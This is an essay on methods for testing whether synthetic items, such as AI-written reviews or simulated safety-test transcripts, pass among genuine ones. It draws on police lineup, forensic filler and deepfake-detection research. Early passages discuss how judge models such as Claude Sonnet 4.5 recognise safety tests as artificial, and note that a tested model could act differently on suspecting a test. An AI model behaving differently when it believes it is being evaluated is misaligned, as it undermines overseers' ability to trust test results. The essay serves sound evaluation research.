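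The outsider has to differ from the fillers about as much as the synthetic item does. A programming session among casual chats would stand out even if the synthetic chats did not, so a high score for it would be uninformative. Telling human judges that there is exactly one synthetic item also raises an ethical problem, because it is false in these trials. The evaluator has to justify the deception and explain it afterwards.

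These checks concern scores that are too high, but a faulty test can also make a score too low. Jedryszek and Crook found that their judge was right only 17% of the time on 20 latents that should have been easy, since each detected a single amino acid. The cause was a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) on the judge's answers. With a limit of 512, it was right 97% of the time. Some arrays should therefore contain a synthetic item so crude that any working judge will find it.

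### Do pairs avoid the problem?

Kissane and colleagues consider pairs more principled than arrays and expect them to make cheating harder. But their own results show that pairs also contain irrelevant cues. Some of their genuine transcripts came from the first author's programming sessions, where less was at stake than in a typical safety test, so they worried that a judge could do well just by assuming the more harmful or dramatic transcript was the test.

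In comparisons where both transcripts were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge conversations with harmful requests to be tests. It found programming sessions the most realistic, with conversations involving users in unusual or vulnerable situations in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. These comparisons are the pairwise version of the check with a genuine outsider, and they show that a judge can favour one item in a pair for a reason other than its origin.

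Pairs still have an advantage over arrays, because a judge comparing two items has to rely on an assumption it already holds, such as a belief from its training or experience that dramatic situations are tests. In an array, the judge can pick up a cue it had never thought of by comparing the genuine items, such as that all the items but one are short or mention the same software.

The judge's ability to compare several items matters for safety tests because the model being tested sees only its own session. If that model suspects that dramatic situations are tests, it can act on the suspicion, so the same bias in a pairwise judge is relevant evidence. But the model cannot notice that its session is longer than four others it has never seen. An array can therefore make a test look easier to recognise than it is for the model taking it. This objection is weaker when the fillers are a broad sample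 of real use, because the model may have learned from its training what real use generally looks like.

For other purposes, the odd-one-out strategy may be part of what the evaluator wants to study. A shopper reads each review alongside others and may well distrust one that does not fit in. An array that reproduces such a page measures whether the synthetic review stands out there, even if the shopper never thinks of AI. The result applies only to pages with similar reviews, and the evaluator should describe it as a measure of standing out.

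The protection that pairs give also depends on the judge's memory. Kissane and colleagues can start a language model afresh for each pair, so it never sees more than one genuine transcript at a time. A person who judges 50 pairs in a row sees 50 genuine items and may gradually notice what many of them share, especially with feedback after each answer. Paulo and Belrose faced this problem when they did their own intruder task, so they mixed the latents at random to make the same one seldom come up several times in a row. An evaluator with human judges can draw the genuine items from many sources or give each person only a few pairs.

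## What do police lineups show about choosing the genuine items?

Police officers who put together a lineup and evaluators who build an array must both keep the person or item under test from standing out for the wrong reason. Decades of lineup experiments, some with thousands of participants, suggest that fillers should share every feature that would let someone who never saw the crime pick out the suspect. If the fillers resemble the suspect more closely than that, witnesses also become less likely to identify a guilty suspect.

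### One suspect among innocent people

In a lineup, a witness to a crime looks at one suspect and several fillers, usually in photographs. The police know that the fillers are innocent, but the suspect may be guilty or innocent. The witness sees everyone at once in a simultaneous lineup and one person at a time in a sequential lineup. In a showup, the witness sees only the suspect and says whether this is the perpetrator.

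The suspect corresponds to the synthetic item, the fillers to the genuine items, and a showup to a standalone judgment. A lineup with an innocent suspect corresponds to a target-absent array.

The lineup analogy has two limits. A witness compares each face with a memory of one person, whereas a judge compares each item with a general idea of what AI output is like. Also, the police use the witness's choice to find out whether the suspect is guilty, while an evaluator already knows which item is synthetic and uses the choice to find out how convincing it is.

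### Where mistaken choices go

A witness who guesses in a fair lineup of six has only a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect, so the five fillers protect innocent suspects from unreliable witnesses. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, showed people a staged theft and then a lineup of six. In their first experiment, 38% of participants chose somebody when the thief was absent, but only 5% chose the innocent suspect. The fillers drew most of the mistaken choices, an effect psychologists call filler siphoning.

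Fillers also draw choices away from guilty suspects, but usually fewer than from innocent ones, since a guilty suspect should match the witness's memory better than the fillers do. For example, the equal-variance model could assume that guilty suspects seem more familiar than innocent people by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and that the witness identifies only faces at least one standard deviation more familiar than the innocent average. In a showup, the witness would then identify 69% of guilty suspects and 16% of innocent ones. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who picks the most familiar face that meets the same criterion would identify 56% of guilty suspects and 11% of innocent ones. The lineup reduces correct identifications by about a fifth and false ones by about a third, so an identification from a lineup is better evidence of guilt.

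However, the witness has not become any better at telling guilty people from innocent ones. With a stricter criterion, the same witness could have kept false identifications to 11% in a showup and still identified 60% of guilty suspects. *Why are lineups better than showups?* (Colloff and Wixted, 2019) explains that siphoning can move performance to a more cautious point on the ROC curve without raising the curve.

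Siphoning is useful only to someone who doesn't know the answer. An evaluator who generated the kettle review gains nothing from it, because a judge who picks a filler has missed the synthetic review. Siphoning would help a magazine editor who suspects that a submitted story is AI-written. The editor could hide the story among four that people certainly wrote and ask a colleague to find the synthetic one, if there is one. If the colleague picks the suspicious story, that is stronger evidence than if the colleague had read it alone and called it synthetic. Over many tests, the colleague's choices of the other stories would also show how often the colleague is wrong.

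### Do fillers also help the witness?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Wells argued that lineups encourage relative judgment, in which witnesses compare the faces with each other and pick the one most like the perpetrator, even if the perpetrator is absent. Wells and other researchers recommended sequential lineups, which make such comparisons harder and push witnesses to compare each face with their memory of the perpetrator.

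Later experiments used ROC curves, counting identifications of guilty suspects as hits and identifications of innocent suspects as false alarms. Wixted and Mickes note in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* that several of these experiments found higher curves for simultaneous lineups than for sequential lineups or showups. Their explanation, called diagnostic-feature detection, is that comparing faces helps the witness.

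Suppose a witness describes a young man with a neck tattoo, and the police arrest a young man with a neck tattoo. The tattoo isn't evidence of his guilt, because the police would not have arrested a man without one. In a showup, where the witness sees only the suspect, the witness may still count it as evidence. If all six men in a lineup have the tattoo, the witness can see that it doesn't distinguish any of them and pay more attention to the eyes or the jaw.

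An array could correct a judge's mistaken ideas about AI in the same way. A judge who thinks exclamation marks are a sign of a chatbot may call a kettle review that uses them synthetic if it is shown alone. Seeing four genuine reviews full of exclamation marks beside it would show the judge that customers use them too.

Wells and colleagues instead attributed the lineup's advantage over the showup to filler siphoning. In *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017) tested that explanation with WITNESS, a computer model that represents a face as 100 numbers and a memory as a partly random copy of them. They simulated 10,000 witnesses for each procedure. When innocent people shared 30% of the perpetrator's features, showups and fair lineups of three, six and twelve had the same ROC curve. When they shared 75%, the lineups did better than showups, but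 lineups of twelve did no better than lineups of three.

The simulated advantage of lineups over showups was smaller than the advantage found in real experiments. The model came closer to the real results when Wetmore and colleagues let the witness's criterion vary, because that reduced performance more in showups than in lineups.

Smith, Smalarz and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Lineups Improve Outside Observers' Discriminability, Not Eyewitnesses' Discriminability*, also reject the idea that fair lineups make witnesses better at telling the culprit from innocent people. They found no such improvement in a forced-choice experiment. They argue that fair lineups instead help an outside observer, such as a detective, who knows which people are fillers and can discount a witness's choice of one.

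Colloff and Wixted separated the two explanations with a new procedure, the simultaneous showup. Participants watched a 30-second video of a mugging or a graffiti attack. Some then saw the suspect alone. Others saw the suspect outlined in red among five similar faces and were told that the other five were not suspects. They answered only whether the outlined man was the culprit. This second group could not choose a filler, so siphoning was impossible, but they could still compare faces.

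In the first experiment, with 1,041 students, the surrounding faces made no difference overall. They raised d′ from 1.12 to 1.48 for the graffiti video but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.25 for the mugging. The graffiti improvement was statistically significant only in an analysis of "yes" answers. Colloff and Wixted attributed the mugging result to an innocent suspect who looked more like the mugger than the fillers did, and replaced him. They concluded from three experiments with over 3,600 people that seeing similar faces improves discrimination.

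An evaluator could use the same display by showing a judge several items labelled as genuine and asking whether one more is synthetic. The celebrity photographs in Kramer and colleagues' experiment worked much like this, and they also raised d′. This design lets the judge compare the item with genuine ones and gives the evaluator a hit rate and a false-alarm rate without converting scores from an array.

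Evidence from sequential lineups is less favourable to diagnostic-feature detection. If comparison helps, people should do worse when they see the faces one at a time, but *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020) reports no easily detected difference once the analysis separates the witness's ability to tell faces apart from the effects of the procedure. Comparison could still help, because a simultaneous lineup also offers more wrong faces to choose from at once, which could offset the benefit. In a sequential lineup, the early faces may interfere with the witness's memory of the perpetrator.

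Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to look for the process itself in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* Their 100 participants studied twelve faces, then tried to find each one in a lineup of six that they knew included it. In three-quarters of the lineups, the researchers pasted the studied face's eyes, nose or mouth onto every filler. People who noticed that a feature was shared might be expected to look at it less, but participants did not, and where they looked did not predict whether they were right. The process may not involve eye movements, so the theory could still be correct, but it lacks the most direct evidence for how it would work.

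### Can people find the suspect without having seen the crime?

A lineup is unfair if the suspect is the only person who fits the witness's description. Researchers check for this by giving the description to mock witnesses, who have not seen the crime, and asking them to pick the lineup member who fits it best. In a fair lineup of six, each member should be picked by about 17% of the mock witnesses.

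The distribution of choices also gives the lineup's effective size, the number of people who are plausible choices. A common measure, developed by Colin Tredoux, is:

effective size = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

Here p₁ is the share of mock witnesses who choose the first person, and so on. The effective size equals the number of people in the lineup if each is chosen equally often, and falls to 1 if all the mock witnesses choose the same person.

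An evaluator can adapt the test to the kettle reviews in two ways. To check the topic, the evaluator shows people the array and the instructions used to generate the synthetic review, such as "a five-star review by someone who drinks a lot of tea", and asks which review fits them best, without mentioning AI. To check the format, the evaluator replaces every letter with an x, leaving only length, layout and punctuation, and asks people to guess which review is synthetic.

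Suppose 50 people take the first test with an array of five. Twenty pick the synthetic review, and 14, 10, 4 and 2 pick the genuine ones:

effective size = 1 / (0.40² + 0.28² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.04²) = 1 / 0.286 = 3.5

The synthetic review attracted 40% of the choices instead of the expected 20%. A difference that large would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests. The array is unfair, because the topic alone helps people find the synthetic review. A judge who dismissed the implausible reviews and guessed among the rest would be right about 29% of the time. Under the usual formula for five items, that would look like a d′ of about 0.3.

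The effective size alone doesn't show which review stands out. If two people had picked the synthetic review and twenty had picked one particular genuine review, the effective size would still be 3.5, but the synthetic review would be hidden. The evaluator therefore needs to report how many people picked the synthetic review as well as the effective size.

Real lineups often have fewer plausible choices than members. Colloff and Wixted cite a study of nine-person lineups in the United Kingdom with average effective sizes of 4.2 to 4.5. Mock witnesses picked the suspect in 12% to 25% of cases, while chance would be 11%. Lineups from *The Jena Eyewitness Research Stimuli (JERS)*, a 2023 collection of staged thefts and matching photographs, were fairer. Mock witnesses picked its two perpetrators from lineups of nine 6.9% and 13.1% of the time, and neither figure clearly differs from chance.

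A lineup can pass the mock-witness test and still be unfair. In Colloff and Wixted's first mugging lineup, 22.5% of mock witnesses picked the innocent suspect, which the researchers considered acceptable. But in another study, people who had seen the mugging viewed the same faces, and 45% of those who chose someone picked him. He resembled the mugger in ways that the written description left out.

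The replacement suspect showed the opposite pattern. Mock witnesses picked him 32.5% of the time, but only 16% of choosers who had seen the video did. The two methods sometimes agree, however. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (2023) compared mock-witness choices with a statistical analysis of eyewitness decisions, and lineups with digitally morphed faces were less fair by both measures.

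For an AI evaluator, a failed test is therefore a reason to rebuild the array, but a pass rules out only the cues that the mock judges could use. For example, if all the genuine reviews came from the same shop and the instructions never mention a shop, mock judges who know the topic won't notice, but a judge who sees many arrays might.

### How similar should the fillers be?

Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description or fillers who look like the suspect. Many American police forces prefer fillers who closely resemble the suspect. Colloff and colleagues tested whether fillers can look too much like the suspect in two experiments with 19,732 participants in total.

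All the fillers were men who fitted a general description of the thief. Other people rated how similar each one looked to the thief and to the innocent suspect, and the researchers sorted them into groups of low, medium and high similarity. In the first experiment, they chose fillers by their similarity to whichever suspect was in the lineup, as the police would. In the second, they always used similarity to the thief, even when the suspect was innocent. Colloff and colleagues report these rates:

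| Similarity of fillers | Guilty suspect identified (first experiment) | Innocent suspect identified (first experiment) | Guilty suspect identified (second experiment) | Innocent suspect identified (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 5% | 62% | 10% |
| Medium | 61% | 5% | 59% | 5% |
| High | 52% | 5% | 49% | 3% |

Fillers who closely resemble a guilty suspect also resemble the witness's memory of the perpetrator, so some witnesses choose them instead of the suspect. But when the suspect is innocent, fillers who resemble him do not necessarily look more like the perpetrator, so they give him no extra protection from being chosen. In the first experiment, less similar fillers therefore improved witnesses' ability to distinguish guilty from innocent suspects.

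In the second experiment, fillers who looked little like the thief made the innocent suspect stand out as well. False identifications rose to 10%, and witnesses were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones than with highly similar fillers. The police could not choose fillers this way, because when their suspect is innocent, they don't know what the perpetrator looks like.

The researchers had predicted both results from a simple model in which a face has 20 features, five of them in the witness's description. All the fillers share those five, and each of their other 15 features has a one-in-five chance of matching the perpetrator's. A typical filler therefore matches on 5 + 3 = 8 features, while a guilty suspect matches on all 20. In the model, each matching feature adds one unit to an impression whose standard deviation is √20. This gives d′ = (20 − 8)/√20, or 2.7. With fillers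 who match on 13 features, d′ falls to 1.6, and with fillers who match only on the five described features, it rises to 3.4.

This advantage depends on the fillers fitting the description. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (2023) reports an experiment that matched fillers only on general demographic characteristics and found no benefit from low similarity. The innocent suspect stood out among the least similar fillers. *Lineup fairness* (2019) found that very similar fillers tended to reduce accuracy, and that letting more facial features vary generally increased it.

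The police want witnesses to identify as many guilty suspects as possible, but an AI evaluator should aim to measure how well a synthetic item passes among ordinary genuine ones. Unusually dissimilar fillers would make the synthetic item seem too easy to detect, and unusually similar ones would make it seem too convincing.

Suppose the evaluator searches a thousand customer reviews for the three that most resemble the synthetic one. Those three will probably come from customers who happen to write like a chatbot. If the chosen reviews seem half a standard deviation more artificial than the average genuine review, a d′ of 1 falls to 0.5, and accuracy in arrays of four falls from 55% to 39%, even though the synthetic review and the judge are the same. If the evaluator also rewrote the genuine reviews in the chatbot's style, the test could no longer detect that style.

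The instructions given to the generator can serve as the witness's description. If the evaluator asked for a 100-word, five-star review of a kettle, the fillers should be five-star kettle reviews of about 100 words, drawn at random from all qualifying genuine reviews. Otherwise, the judge could identify the synthetic review by a feature the evaluator imposed. If the instructions didn't set a length, the evaluator should let the fillers vary in length, because unusual length may be one of the generator's faults.

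Simulated safety tests need a different rule for which features the fillers should match, because the evaluator's own scenario may reveal that the test is synthetic. An evaluator who asks for a dramatic plot and then picks only dramatic deployment transcripts as fillers has removed a difference that the comparison should measure. The fillers can still match the test's type of task, such as programming, if the evaluator wants to know whether the test passes as real programming work.

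Editing the genuine items to match the synthetic one is risky. In Pennekamp and colleagues' experiment, people found the studied face more often when every filler had that face's eyes, nose or mouth, even though a feature shared by every face can't distinguish one from another. One explanation the researchers offer is that the feature looked most natural on its original face. Similarly, an unedited synthetic review could stand out among genuine reviews that had been shortened.

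### Fingerprints among fillers

Forensic laboratories have tried lineups for a task that depends on perception rather than memory. An examiner normally compares a mark from the crime scene with only the suspect's sample. The examiner may also know that the suspect has confessed, which can make the mark and the sample seem more alike. In 1987, Larry Miller found that trainee examiners comparing human hair made fewer errors when the suspect's sample appeared among several others.

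Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013), in *Forensic science testing*, called this the filler-control method and proposed it for three reasons. Examiners don't know which sample is the suspect's, so information about the case influences them less. Matches to fillers show how often examiners make mistakes in real cases, even though the truth about the suspect is unknown. Learning about these mistakes should also make examiners less overconfident.

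Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested the method on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. Each participant judged eight fingerprints from mock crime scenes, four with a matching suspect and four without. Some compared each crime-scene print with the suspect's print alone, while others compared it with the suspect's print and three fillers, and were told whenever they wrongly chose a filler. All participants could answer that no print matched.

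| Participants and procedure | Guilty suspect matched | Innocent suspect matched | Filler chosen when suspect was innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, suspect alone | 68% | 36% | – |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 38% | 13% | 60% |
| Forensic students, suspect alone | 67% | 30% | – |
| Forensic students, with fillers | 45% | 10% | 53% |

With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, 74% of the undergraduates' matches to a suspect were correct with fillers and 65% without. But when the suspect was innocent, only 27% correctly answered "no match" with fillers, compared with 64% without. Fillers protected innocent suspects mostly because participants wrongly matched a filler instead.

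"No match" answers also became less reliable. Undergraduates who gave them were right 56% of the time with fillers and 67% without. An array can therefore make an accusation more reliable and an acquittal less reliable. If the magazine editor's colleague saw the suspicious story among others and didn't pick it, that would be weaker evidence that a person wrote it than if the colleague had seen it alone and judged it genuine.

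Experienced examiners are more careful. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* found that 43 examiners made fewer correct identifications with arrays and called the evidence inconclusive more often. They rarely made errors, but the arrays exposed a few that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The benefit also depends on fair fillers. In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) asked 541 students to compare a still from a crime video with either one mugshot or six. Showing six mugshots made identifications of the suspect more reliable only on the assumption that an innocent suspect would attract no more than one-sixth of the mistaken choices.

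Yuen's re-analysis of an earlier experiment with ten faces shows how much depends on assuming that all the fillers are equally plausible. Participants found the right face 72% of the time when it was present, and wrongly chose someone 26% of the time when it was absent. If every wrong choice had fallen on an innocent suspect, 73% of identifications would have been correct. If the wrong choices had been spread evenly over ten faces, the figure would have been 97%. An evaluator who makes the same assumption about the fillers in an array can overstate the array's benefits.

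By Rath and colleagues' measure, undergraduates were more overconfident with the filler-control method. Their confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points with fillers and by less than one point without. That measure counts filler choices as errors only when the suspect was innocent, and puts accuracy at 34% with fillers and 65% without. Average confidence must therefore have been about 62% with fillers and 66% without, a small difference given how much harder the task was with fillers.

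Feedback produced no measurable improvement over the eight trials, though that is little time to learn. The forensic students were overconfident by 28 points with fillers, but slightly underconfident without them. Professional examiners might do better, especially if they could answer "inconclusive", which the experiment did not allow.

High confidence was still informative when participants chose the suspect. Undergraduates who were at least 91% confident that the suspect matched were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. Confidence in choosing a filler is much less informative about the suspect, because it reflects how well that filler matches. This is another reason for evaluators to ask for a ranking of the whole array.

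Rath and colleagues also describe a way to expose examiners' errors without fillers. An intermediary gives the examiner two pairs of prints, one from the case and one with a known answer, without saying which is which. The examiner judges each pair as usual, and mistakes on the known pair give an error rate. Nobody has tested this method yet, but it would avoid making each comparison harder.

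## What changes when there may be no synthetic item, or the judge is not told to look?

A shopper reading kettle reviews differs from a judge in a laboratory in three ways. Synthetic reviews may be rare, nobody has told the shopper that any are present, and the shopper does not have to pick one out as synthetic. Experiments often change two of these conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which one altered the result. On their own, rarity and warnings each mostly affect how much evidence a judge demands before calling an item synthetic. A judge with no reason to look for synthetic items can notice something odd without thinking of AI.

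### When synthetic items are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Searchers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In breast cancer screening, radiologists miss perhaps 20% to 30% of cancers. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about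 half of those misses.

Observers could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a task with targets in about half of the displays and one with targets in 1% to 30% of them. Rarity made observers much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell whether a target was present. The shifts were largest in the smallest studies, so 1.8 may be an overestimate.

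This reluctance is often sensible. Suppose a judge misses 7% of synthetic reviews and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If the judge becomes more cautious and misses 30%, with no change in sensitivity, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.5%. Among 1,000 reviews, ten of them synthetic, the more cautious judge would catch seven synthetic reviews instead of nine, but would wrongly accuse about five customers instead of about 50.

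Judges may also give up too soon. The dual threshold model, a leading account of these errors, has one threshold for calling an item a target and another for how long to search before answering "absent". Caruso and colleagues' result does not rule out early quitting, because people who stop early find fewer targets and make fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter criterion. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early quitting does not explain the errors in dynamic search.

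Slowing people down has had mixed results. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays reduced the shift, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt in which slower responses did not help. Of the seven remedies tried there, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Feedback partly determines which way the criterion moves. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, observers shifted further towards "absent" when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they learned from the feedback that targets were rare. Without feedback, people who sort single items into categories can instead widen a category as its members become scarce, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change.

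A study of political speeches found a similar effect. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The share of fabricated speeches was 20% for some participants and 80% for others, and nobody was told the share or given feedback until the end. Those who saw few fabrications were more suspicious: they were 5.8 percentage points more accurate on the fabricated speeches and 7.2 points less accurate on the real ones. They may have expected a more even mix and looked for fakes among the real speeches. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the shift would not have been visible from that figure alone.

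When synthetic items are rare, an evaluator who gives judges feedback should therefore expect more misses, and one who gives none may see more false alarms. Neither problem affects the choice within a pair, or within an array that always contains one synthetic item, because every trial has a synthetic item to find.

### When the judge expects an impostor

The best-known demonstration of a warning's effect comes from psychiatry. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people had gained admission to psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices, and that staff had detected none of them. When staff at a teaching hospital doubted that they would make such a mistake, Rosenhan told them that one or more impostors would seek admission during the next three months and asked them to rate how likely each new patient was to be an impostor.

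The staff rated 193 patients. There were 41 whom at least one staff member was highly confident were impostors, and 23 who were suspected by at least one psychiatrist. Rosenhan reported that nobody from his group had gone to the hospital.

The 41 patients make up 21% of the total, but a typical staff member may have wrongly suspected a far smaller share. If ten people rated every patient independently and each wrongly suspected 2.4% of them, about 21% of patients would be suspected by at least one person. Only 19 patients were suspected by both a psychiatrist and another staff member. Rosenhan had no comparison group of staff who rated patients without a warning, so we cannot tell from the result how much the warning increased suspicion.

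Later doubts about Rosenhan's work weaken the evidence further. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan reported that the records of Rosenhan's own hospital stay described more serious symptoms than his published account did. Cahalan could trace only one of the other seven impostors, plus a ninth whom Rosenhan had left out after a favourable stay. These findings concern the first study, but the follow-up is also hard to check because Rosenhan did not name the hospital. The follow-up is still a clear example of how a test without impostors can expose false alarms, but it is a poor source for estimating how common they are.

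Public awareness of deepfakes may work like a standing warning. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which people heard one clip at a time and called it real or fake. Half the clips were fake. Accuracy on fake clips barely changed between the two studies (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical but no worse at hearing signs of synthesis.

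The figures support only the first half of that conclusion. By the usual formulas, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92, and the criterion moved from zero to −0.10. The fakes in the later study were harder to tell from real speech, and listeners detected about as many only because they labeled more clips of both kinds as fake. The studies also drew their real recordings from different collections, so some of those in the later study may sound stranger.

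A warning may add little once judges are already looking. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to act as moderators of a social media platform and mark any stretch of speech that sounded artificial. Some read that a hostile actor was targeting users, and others that the clips came from a groundbreaking technology. This difference had no main effect on detection. However, the sample was small, and both groups had instructions to search for artificial speech, so the experiment did not test listeners who were not looking for it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, cites a study in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some results.

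### Letting the judge answer "none"

The hospital staff in Rosenhan's study could suspect any number of patients. If they had been told to pick one impostor from each group of five, they would have accused one patient in every group, and no one could have known whether they suspected that patient or were only following instructions.

An experiment on writing, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), had the same difficulty. Judges had to pick the "human" text from pairs in which both writers had used AI assistance. The writers had worked under different degrees of scrutiny. In 1,999 answers, the judges picked the control group's text 45.9% of the time. If the answers were independent, a result that far from 50% is unlikely to be chance, so the judges were probably responding to some difference between the texts. But they had no way to say that both texts involved AI, so we can't tell from their answers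 whether any of them thought so.

Target-absent arrays, which contain only genuine items, solve this problem if the judge may answer "none". The figures below are new calculations from the equal-variance model for two judges who see arrays of five. Both have a d′ of 1, but one is cautious and the other suspicious:

| Result | Cautious judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the synthetic item when forced to choose | 49% | 49% |
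| Finds the synthetic item when "none" is allowed | 15% | 41% |
| Accuses a genuine item when a synthetic one is present | 7% | 36% |
| Accuses a genuine item when all five are genuine | 10% | 60% |

The forced choice correctly shows that the judges are equally sensitive, but it does not show that the suspicious judge would call an item synthetic in three out of five all-genuine arrays. Evaluators can omit the "none" option if they only want to measure how well judges can tell the items apart. To learn what judges would do with a page of real reviews, they need that option and enough all-genuine arrays to estimate the last row.

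Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, used a partial version of this design. They showed people in the United Kingdom five short videos of Tom Cruise, the fourth a well-made deepfake. They told 365 participants that at least one video was a deepfake and asked them which ones were. Of these participants, just 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and 45% picked more than one video.

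The warned participants did better than guessing, although Lewis and colleagues describe their detection as poor. About 55% of them picked a single video, and 39% of those chose the deepfake. If they had picked at random, 20% would have been right, or 11% of the whole warned group. The 39% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 if the position of the video made no difference. However, the deepfake was always fourth, so the experiment cannot rule out a preference for that position.

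Warned participants often called genuine videos deepfakes, which suggests that the warning made them suspicious, as Lewis and colleagues argue. The evidence is incomplete, because every warned participant saw a deepfake and the warning ruled out the possibility that there was none. The study could have measured the effect of a warning by itself if it had told another group that there might be a deepfake and then shown them five genuine videos.

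### Saying nothing about the test

Lewis and colleagues did include a target-absent group for participants who received no warning. After watching the videos, 32.9% of people whose set included the deepfake said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. Without the target-absent group, an evaluator might have reported that a third of viewers notice a deepfake unprompted. In both groups, people most often named the second video, which was genuine.

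People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were not significantly better at telling whether their set contained the deepfake. Their knowledge seems to have lowered their threshold for reporting.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, came closest to an embedded design with unsuspecting judges. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that they were testing the usability of voice messages. A narrator sent each person five WhatsApp messages, each with three statements about a country, and the participant replied with the false one. One of the five messages was a deepfake of the narrator's voice. They played the same kind of noise behind all the messages to hide the difference in background sound. They also asked participants to report anything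 unusual.

None of the 31 people remarked on the deepfake during the conversation. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 mentioned that its sound quality was poorer, but only one (3.2%) described a sign of a deepfake. The researchers then revealed that they had sent one and asked which it was. Twenty-six people (83.9%) picked only the deepfake, and four more picked it along with a genuine message.

Recognition rose from 3% to 84% after participants were both told that there was a deepfake and asked to find it. A strict criterion is unlikely to explain why so few reported it before then. Picking the deepfake out of five messages 84% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. If listeners had judged each message against a fixed criterion and recognised a deepfake that clear only 3.2% of the time, the criterion would have been so strict that only about one genuine message in 40,000 would cross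 it.

More likely, they were not judging authenticity at all. About a third said it had not occurred to them that a recording might be fake, and that they had taken the poor quality as normal while concentrating on the game. They could hear the difference but did not connect it with AI until the researchers pointed out the connection.

The odd-one-out strategy may also explain part of the 84%. More than half of the participants said they chose the message because it was different from the others, while 23% named typical signs of a deepfake. The deepfake was made with YourTTS, an early open voice-cloning tool, and experts rated its quality as only "fair". With 31 people, the true rate of unprompted detection could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%, and better clones would presumably lower it.

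Groh and colleagues' speech experiments allow a rough comparison between people who are looking for fabrications and people who are not. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, and counted the answers that voiced a suspicion of fabrication. The 1,006 people in their experiment on frequency had judged speeches from the same set for authenticity. The d′ values are new calculations, and those for the direct question assume a neutral criterion:

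| Form of the speech | Fabricated speeches suspected, unprompted | Real speeches suspected, unprompted | d′, unprompted | Accuracy when asked directly | d′ when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% | 1.1 | 74% | 1.3 |
| Sound only | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.2 | 65% | 0.8 |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.2 | 58% | 0.4 |

With video, the unprompted viewers distinguished fabricated speeches from real ones nearly as well as the people who were looking for fakes, but they voiced suspicion much less often. With sound alone, they also lost most of their ability to tell the two apart, perhaps because they were paying attention to what the politician was saying.

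Participants also saw one crude deepfake, in which a man's face visibly changed shape. 86.5% of answers mentioned a fabrication, so people did report a fault when it was obvious. When that video came first, suspicion of real speeches rose by 6.3 percentage points. One obvious fake can therefore make unsuspecting judges suspicious of later items and spoil the rest of the test.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) covertly submitted scripts written entirely by AI to five modules of a psychology degree at a British university. The markers, who were marking as usual, missed 94% of the AI scripts. The AI scripts' grades averaged half a grade boundary higher than real students' grades. The scripts were written by GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

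The 6% is a hit rate, which alone does not measure the markers' sensitivity. Reporting a student for misconduct also takes time and needs grounds, so a marker with doubts may well say nothing. Scarfe and colleagues wanted to know how the examination system performs, and the result is better evidence of that than of whether psychologists can recognise AI writing.

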